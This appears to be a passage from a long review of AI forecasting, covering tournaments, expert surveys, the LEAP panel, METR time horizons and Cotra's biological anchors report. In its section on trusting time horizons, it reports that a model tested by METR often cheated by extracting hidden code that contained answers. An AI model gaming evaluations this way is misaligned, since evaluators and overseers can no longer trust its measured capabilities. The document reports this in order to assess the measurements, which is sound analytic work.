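| CO₂ captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. People who choose to work on a technology may tend to expect it to advance quickly, whether or not it does. If so, the experts' better scores on AI were partly due to luck. Two climate questions are too few to establish this, but a test of expertise would need to include fields where progress was slow as well as fields where it was fast.

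Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the recent trend. COVID-19 case forecasters also had trouble beating their no-change baseline. The rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. A no-change forecast would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, so its good average across all the questions does not make it a safe rule for a fast-moving field.

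Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual. There is weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than predicting no change, and no evidence that they were more accurate than extrapolating the trend. The superforecasters shared the error of being too cautious about AI, and taking a median does not correct a shared error.

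### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose views of the distant future to trust. AI specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but if the people who worried more about AI had also been more accurate on the 38 questions, that would be a reason to take their worries more seriously.

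The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to learn which kinds of forecaster deserve more weight on long-range questions. Such tournaments would produce much more evidence than two experiments can, but the 2022 results give little reason to expect that people who forecast next year's benchmarks well will also be more accurate about 2100.

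Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, with prizes for persuasion, neither side had materially changed the other's view. The outcomes of long-run questions were not yet known, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Karger and colleagues think that people look harder for evidence that supports their own view when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. Karger told Rodriguez that in a follow-up project, people worried about AI and sceptics spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and barely converged.

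Discussion brought the superforecasters closer to agreement. Their estimates of when advanced AI would arrive became 38% less spread out over the tournament, measured by the standard deviation, while the AI experts' estimates became 35% more spread out. Closer agreement among people who have been reading each other's arguments is weak evidence that they are right, because they may have come to share the same error.

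The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the AI experts' median was 2046. The answers also depended on the wording. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, would say by 2050 that AGI existed. In the survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the economy as profoundly. The second definition is stricter, but the deadline is 20 years later. Some of the superforecasters' other answers were plainly inconsistent. They gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would by 2100.

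The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The later survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and the institute has since run new panels on AI. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

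## Expert surveys and panels on AI since 2023

Since the 2022 tournament, researchers have asked thousands more people similar questions, and some have questioned the same people again to see whether they had changed their minds. The dates people give for advanced AI have mostly become earlier, but they still depend heavily on who answers and on the wording of the question.

### Dates that depend on the wording

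Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences, about 15% of those contacted.

Respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each gave three points, such as the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey. The date therefore moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after moving one year earlier in the previous six.

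A smaller group answered a question about occupations instead of tasks, and their average forecast reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. Earlier surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years. These gaps are surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about occupations first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about what was feasible.

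The answers also depended on the question format. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date weights the two formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

The change between surveys is more trustworthy than the date, because the wording stayed the same. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. But the researchers' views on particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date became only one year earlier on average, and for 11 it became later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and seem to have changed the researchers' general impression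 of AI more than their estimates for particular tasks.

### The AI Digest survey

A survey about the coming year can be scored much sooner. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published the results.

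| Question | Level at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
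| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion (August) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were far better than those of 2021 and 2022, but about two-thirds of the forecasters answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

Forecasters made their largest benchmark error on Cybench. Judging by the few dozen written explanations, some had ignored the trend in scores and relied on a feeling that the test was hard. Others expected companies not to publicize high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

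Part of the revenue miss came from old data. The survey gave forecasters a figure of $4.7 billion from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic alone were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated starting point explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew to about 4.8 times its starting level, while many respondents had extrapolated from earlier growth of two or three times a year.

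Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving median probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much, but forecasters were clearly better at predicting test scores than their consequences. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

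The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that helped run the survey, notes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the benchmark forecasts were about right. It says this "would naively indicate" that AI is on track to outdo humans at every task by 2030, the forecasters' median date. The inference is weak because people who expected that milestone after 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected it earlier. Some people who expect it later think scores will rise quickly but doubt that high scores bring machines much closer to replacing workers.

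The 2026 edition, which closed on 25 January, covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. Its questions run to the end of the year, so the forecasts cannot be scored yet.

### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to continue it until 2028. The panel includes 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public and more than 300 experts, among them computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Panelists answer a new set of questions roughly every month, and the institute repeats some questions later.

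Repeating a question to the same people shows whether they have changed their minds. If 50 people expect a milestone in 2040 and 50 expect it in 2060, the average is 2050. If 20 of the second group then skip the next survey, the average falls to 2047.5 even though nobody has changed their mind. This kind of shift can't be completely ruled out in Grace's surveys, because the 2023 survey had about four times as many participants as the 2022 one and drew on more conferences, though the added conferences didn't seem to affect the answers.

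Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing. They wrote 1.7 million words in the first three rounds, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, used to describe why some expect fast progress and others slow. They also separated two kinds of uncertainty. Experts are individually unsure, and they disagree with one another:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts.

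Each part was about half of the total, so the typical expert's own range was only about 71% (√0.5) as wide as the whole panel's. Someone who relied on a single expert's range would underestimate how uncertain experts are as a group.

Experts' professions explain little of their disagreement. When the institute compared its groups of experts in pairs, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance.

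Forecasters' explanations can also change how a headline number should be read. In February 2026 the institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability, by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. In its summary, it called superforecasters the "most bullish group". Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) pointed out that many of those superforecasters thought an early win would mean little. They wrote that the test compares AI with human forecasts from 2024, includes many questions on weather, sport and finance that favour machines, and gives AI systems so many attempts that one may win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this argument, but the comments it quotes support the argument.

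### A vote share mistaken for a probability

LEAP's first round included scenarios for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, finds cures for cancer and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute at first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

Readers objected in November 2025 that the experts hadn't given probabilities. The question was what percentage of the panel would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Suppose that in a world of fast progress half the panel would choose "rapid", and that in any other world only 5% would. An expert who gives the fast world a 40% chance expects a share of

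0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%.

The 23% answer is therefore compatible with a 40% chance of fast progress. It would equal the probability of fast progress if panellists were certain to be unanimous, but they already disagree about what AI can do today.

Critics also thought the slow scenario described too much progress. It included AI that could do about half of freelance software jobs lasting eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee. Respondents who expected less progress still had to count their forecast as slow. A co-author of the report replied that panellists were choosing only the closest match and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. The institute had used a predicted vote because this method can reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer, as it did in the 2022 tournament.

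By early December the institute had corrected the wording in its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid description.

### The 2026 round

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers LEAP's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel again rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver. On that scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

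Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's forecasts hardly changed. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, 11% lowered theirs by more than a point, and 74% stayed within a point.

The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute defined AGI this time as a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

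Because the condition has an 80% chance of holding, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore about 2057, but this is a rough estimate because it combines medians from different people.

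| Who answered | Year of survey | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines better at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Digest respondents | 2024–25 | Machines better at every task | 2030 |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |
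| LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |

LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to reach than machines that do every task. Yet the LEAP experts gave it a later date than AI researchers in 2023 gave the harder milestone, despite more than two further years of rapid progress. The two groups may have held different views, or the LEAP experts may have allowed for the time it would take most of the panel to agree that AGI had arrived. The 17-year gap between AI Digest's respondents and the LEAP superforecasters also has more to do with who took part than with evidence, since both groups had access to much the same facts.

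### Time horizons

LEAP's panel was too cautious about the near future. One question was about the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task an AI agent completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

METR pays skilled people to do each task and times them, then lets the AI system attempt it. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In a simple version,

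log odds of success = β × ln(h/t),

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the log odds are zero and the chance is 50%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI system usually finishes them much faster. It doesn't mean that AI can replace someone for a day and a half, because the tasks are self-contained pieces of software work with answers a computer can check, and the people METR timed were new to them, as a freelancer would be.

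When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast and most of the way to the other two.

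An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies doubling about every seven months, roughly the rate from 2019 to 2025. Some more recent data suggested doubling every four months, which would have taken the horizon past six hours. Forecasters had to choose which period to extrapolate from, and the median forecasts match the slower rate.

Cotra, who works at METR and knew the measure well, made a similar choice in January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative.

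The latest time-horizon figure is about a week of human work. METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, after adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish week-long tasks and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

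### How far to trust the measure

The measurements have become less certain as horizons have grown. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. Counting those attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

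Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extend the trend assume instead that each doubling will be about as hard as the last.

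The growth rate of METR's time horizons may be more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Forecasting models that extrapolate horizons, such as the one behind the AI 2027 scenario, depend on both the level and the growth rate.

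A bigger question is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For September, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam converted the larger figure from another index of benchmark scores, which may account for some of the gap but is unlikely to account for all of it.

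METR's new tasks support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models' designs were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

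### The Millennium Prize forecast

AI has advanced in mathematics much faster than the panel expected. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In the survey behind LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), held from 18 August to 15 September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially assist in solving one by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. In 2023, Grace's respondents had given AI a 50% chance of solving problems of this kind by 2050.

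In November 2026, 14 months after the LEAP survey, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, made with AI.

On the question as LEAP asked it, the median expert did fairly well. A 60% forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.16, against 0.49 for the 30% forecasters. But the score ignores how early the proof came. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 would imply

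1 − 0.4^(1.2/15) ≈ 7%

by November 2026. Most panellists probably expected AI to improve, which would put more of the chance in later years and make the figure lower still. Even the experts at 81% would have had only about 12% by then. The same calculation for Grace's respondents also gives about 7%.

This was a single event, but AI was already ahead of forecasts in mathematics before the proof. Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviewed ten forecasts she had made in January. She had given AI only about a 20% chance of writing a paper by the end of the year that was publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open problems. She thought AI had beaten the forecast in spirit, though she doubted that it could yet explain its results well enough to write the paper.

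Overall, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but progress in video and logistics was only about on schedule. She had given AI a 20% chance of organising a wedding for 100 guests by the end of 2026, and in August it was nowhere near doing so.

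## The biological anchors report and its revised dates

Cotra made her best-known forecast in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI safety. She estimated the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She calculated it instead of asking people for a date, as surveys and panels do, and published her inputs, so anyone can check them against what has happened since.

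She released the work that September as *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) and asked readers not to spread its charts, because the numbers were still changing and did not represent the foundation's official view. The report became the starting point for most later arguments about when advanced AI will arrive.

### From brains to a date

Cotra assumed that the limiting factor in AI progress is computation, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. Many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and only worked well once researchers had enough computing power. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* divides her question into how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford them.

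Nobody had trained such a model, so there were no past cases to count. The human brain is the one known example of general intelligence, and Cotra asked how much computation it took to produce a brain. The answer depends on what counts as training, so she used six comparisons, or "anchors", and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median need (operations) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
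| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like network learns from tasks lasting 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 30% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks last 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 60% |
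| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks last 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 80% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with roughly the brainpower of a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because it implied that systems already built by 2020 had a good chance of being transformative, which they weren't.

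Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural network anchors. They assume that a model needs about as many operations as a brain to process one second of human experience, which for a language model is three or four words. The total computation then depends on how much experience training takes, which in turn depends on how long it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better. This is immediate when a model is learning to guess the next word, but might take months when it is learning to run a research project. Cotra considered this delay the largest uncertainty.

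For the second question she projected three trends. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the total weight of the anchors that a developer could afford by then. If each anchor were a single number, the chance would be 30% in a year when a developer could afford 10³⁴ operations, and 60% once it could afford 10³⁵. Cotra used a spread around each anchor, so the chance rises gradually. She estimated about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and rounded the median year to 2050.

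### Needs and growth rates

If computation grows at a steady rate, the wait is

years = log(operations needed ÷ operations in the largest run today) ÷ log(yearly growth).

Growth here means growth in effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Suppose 10³⁴ operations are needed, the largest run today uses 10²⁵, and effective computation grows by a factor of 4.5 each year. The requirement is a billion times larger than today's run, so reaching it would take log(10⁹)/log(4.5), or about 13.8 years.

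If the computation needed is a thousand times larger or smaller than estimated, the date moves by log(1,000)/log(4.5), or 4.6 years. An error in the growth rate has a larger effect because it applies to every year of the wait. If computation grows 2.5 times a year instead of 4.5, the wait is 23 years, and if it grows 10 times a year, the wait is nine. Critics mostly argued about the anchors, which differ by factors of thousands or more, but a modest error in the growth rate can matter as much.

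### The 2022 revision

In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030 and raised its chance by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed seven reasons for the earlier date.

First, she lowered the bar for a transformative model. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Second, and as a result, she reconsidered whether the model had to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, which would take training on long tasks. A system that mostly writes code for AI research might not need that ability. Third, she gave explicit weight to the idea that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain might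 be enough. Her short-horizon anchor had assumed tasks averaging about 32 seconds, while a language model's tasks last about one second.

Fourth, profitable AI would attract more money for research, and AI would start to do some of that research, so trends could speed up. Fifth, making models bigger had kept improving them. Sixth, scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected, as in Steinhardt's contest. Last, she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. With her assumptions about growth after 2025, that correction alone makes her forecast about two and a half years earlier.

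Cotra also gave two weaker reasons for a later date. Companies had been slower than she expected to build valuable products from language models, and DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that a network of a given size should train on more data than she had assumed. Readers disputed the second reason because the older, less efficient training method was still available, so a better one could only reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Cotra's reasoning holds only if the model's size is fixed, as anchoring to the brain implies.

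One reader pointed out that the new probabilities imply a 3.75% chance per year from 2036 to 2040 but only 1% per year in the decade after. Cotra replied that it would be hard to keep raising spending once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars, though she was not sure exactly how the numbers worked out. A reader objected that such a sharp drop makes sense only for someone fairly sure the slowdown will come right around 2040.

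Most of the change came from rethinking what counts as transformative and what a model would need to learn. Only the fifth, sixth and seventh reasons rest on new facts, so it is hard to treat the revision as the correction of an error. Cotra acknowledged that she was under pressure in both directions. A large change would make her earlier view look unreasonable, which was a reason to move too little, but most of her friends expected AI soon, which pushed her the other way.

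### What happened to the inputs

The report's growth rates can already be scored, although its forecast date can't. In February 2026, Scott Alexander scored them in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a comparison by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, the product of a 3.6-fold increase in computation and a 3.0-fold improvement in algorithms.

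Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She made a smaller mistake by leaving out the lengthening of training runs. Her large error was expecting algorithms to improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year. This error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale.

Her main source on algorithmic progress was a study of six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019, which found that the computation needed to match the 2012 system halved every 16 months. She also had a summary of six other fields, with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate than the main study's because researchers could work directly on a narrow test but not yet on transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

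A rough version of her calculation shows how much it mattered. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the middle of her weighted anchors is 3 × 10³⁴ operations. The table leaves out her limits on spending and prices, and the faster spending growth she expected before 2025.

| Inputs | Yearly growth | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 | 2.5 times | 2049 |
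| Same rates, with a need 1,000 times smaller | 2.5 | 2042 |
| Algorithms improve as in the image study | 3.1 | 2043 |
| Algorithms improve as Epoch AI measured | 5.6 | 2035 |
| Everything grows as Epoch AI measured | 10.7 | 2031 |

Correcting the input Cotra had researched least moves the forecast date further than a thousandfold error in the estimated computing requirement would. She assumed slower algorithmic progress than the image study showed, which made the date only about six years later.

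Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, had called the forecast overconfident because Cotra used single values instead of ranges for core inputs such as algorithmic progress. The criticism is fair, but ranges taken from her sources would not have been enough. Halving times of 13 to 36 months give dates from 2041 to 2051 in the rough calculation. Her sources measured progress in matching an old image-recognition score, which is an easy target, and Alexander reports that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had used the wrong reference class for algorithms, whether or not the brain is a good one for the computing power needed.

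At the faster rate, the choice of anchor also matters less. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are 100,000 times apart, a gap that growth of 10.7 times a year would cover in under five years. If that rate has held, effective computation passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ around 2025, and nobody has yet built AI that matches Cotra's definition. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, the lowest of them, but Cotra had given it a weight of only 5%.

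### Is the brain a fit comparison?

Yudkowsky made a more basic objection, that the computation in brains or in evolution was almost no guide to how much an AI would need, since engineers would not copy either. He thought the right method might need far less, and that forecasters can't use trends in computing power to predict when someone will find it. He called such forecasts a trick that never works. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, had made one in 1988, predicting human-level machines by 2010, and later moved the date to 2040. The record is less one-sided, though, because Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar comparisons around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s.

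Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) that the report was a tool for informing a forecast, not a complete forecast. He also argued, in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that the report's value lay in setting limits on the date. This is a reasonable defence of the evolution anchor, which suggests that AI should be possible by the time developers can afford as much computation as evolution used, but a weaker defence of a published probability distribution, because readers were bound to treat Cotra's figure of only an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 as a forecast.

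Alexander thinks events have so far favoured Cotra on method and Yudkowsky on timing. Progress has come from more computation and steadily better algorithms, and no new idea has made the calculation irrelevant. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so 2050 was too late either way. Alexander notes that Davidson's later version of the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates, and he counts this in the method's favour because many current forecasts are similar. But that agreement doesn't show the date is right, especially since some of those forecasters learned from Cotra's model.

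*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that estimating how much computation a transformative model would need was the hard part, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. Nobody can know that until someone trains such a model. There is better evidence that her estimate was arbitrary. To convert the brain's computation into a machine's, she assumed that 2020 algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. As David Schneider-Joseph pointed out in a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, she based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. They would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they gave almost no information about 2020 algorithms.

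Alexander finds that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model trained on tasks of hours to days barely changes the result. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in April 2020, objected to combining the anchors at all because they contradict one another. Averaging hypotheses is normal when only one can be true, but the weights then have to represent real beliefs about each, and here they were mostly judgement.

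Yudkowsky argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) that the late date had guided Open Philanthropy's grants and crowded out better forecasts. Several commenters disputed how widely people had accepted that date. One recalled a 2017 exercise in which eight staff members of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median dates for AGI, and the median of their answers was 2034.

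### Critics who think the dates are too early

Other critics thought the report's dates for advanced AI were too early. Lin doubted in *Biological Anchors External Review* that the architectures of 2022 would scale up to AGI. She added that nobody knows how to define a set of possible designs that contains a workable one and is small enough to search. Without such a set, even the enormous amount of computation estimated for evolution doesn't guarantee success by any date.

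One reader of the 2022 revision objected that Cotra had left out events, such as regulation, that might halt progress. If governments delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no interference would look bad, however good its inputs. Another reader doubted her first reason for the earlier date, because large experiments are limited by computing power as well as by researchers, so AI researchers might speed up progress less than she supposed.

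Some people still defend later dates. One reply to Yudkowsky in 2025 put the median for transformative AI, as Cotra had defined it, at about 2045. In an Epoch AI essay, the expected time until AI could do all remote work was about 20 years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a median of 50 years for AI that could sustain itself without people, and less than a 10% chance of it within 20. In the same conversation, Cotra thought such AI was more likely than not within ten years.

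By 2026 she had replaced the single date with a series of milestones. In Planned Obsolescence she defines "adequacy" as the point when AI research would continue at all if every human researcher stopped. "Parity" comes when losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would speed it up. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. That puts parity around 2030. Parity is probably the closest of the three to her 2022 definition of transformative AI, for which her median was 2040, so her forecast on a similar standard has moved about ten years earlier in four years. But she warns that when powerful AI seems only a few years away, changing the definition can double or triple the wait.

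### What the successors kept

Later forecasters mostly kept effective computation as their measure but changed how they estimated the amount needed. Tom Davidson's 2023 model instead kept Cotra's anchors and added the effect of AI systems doing AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

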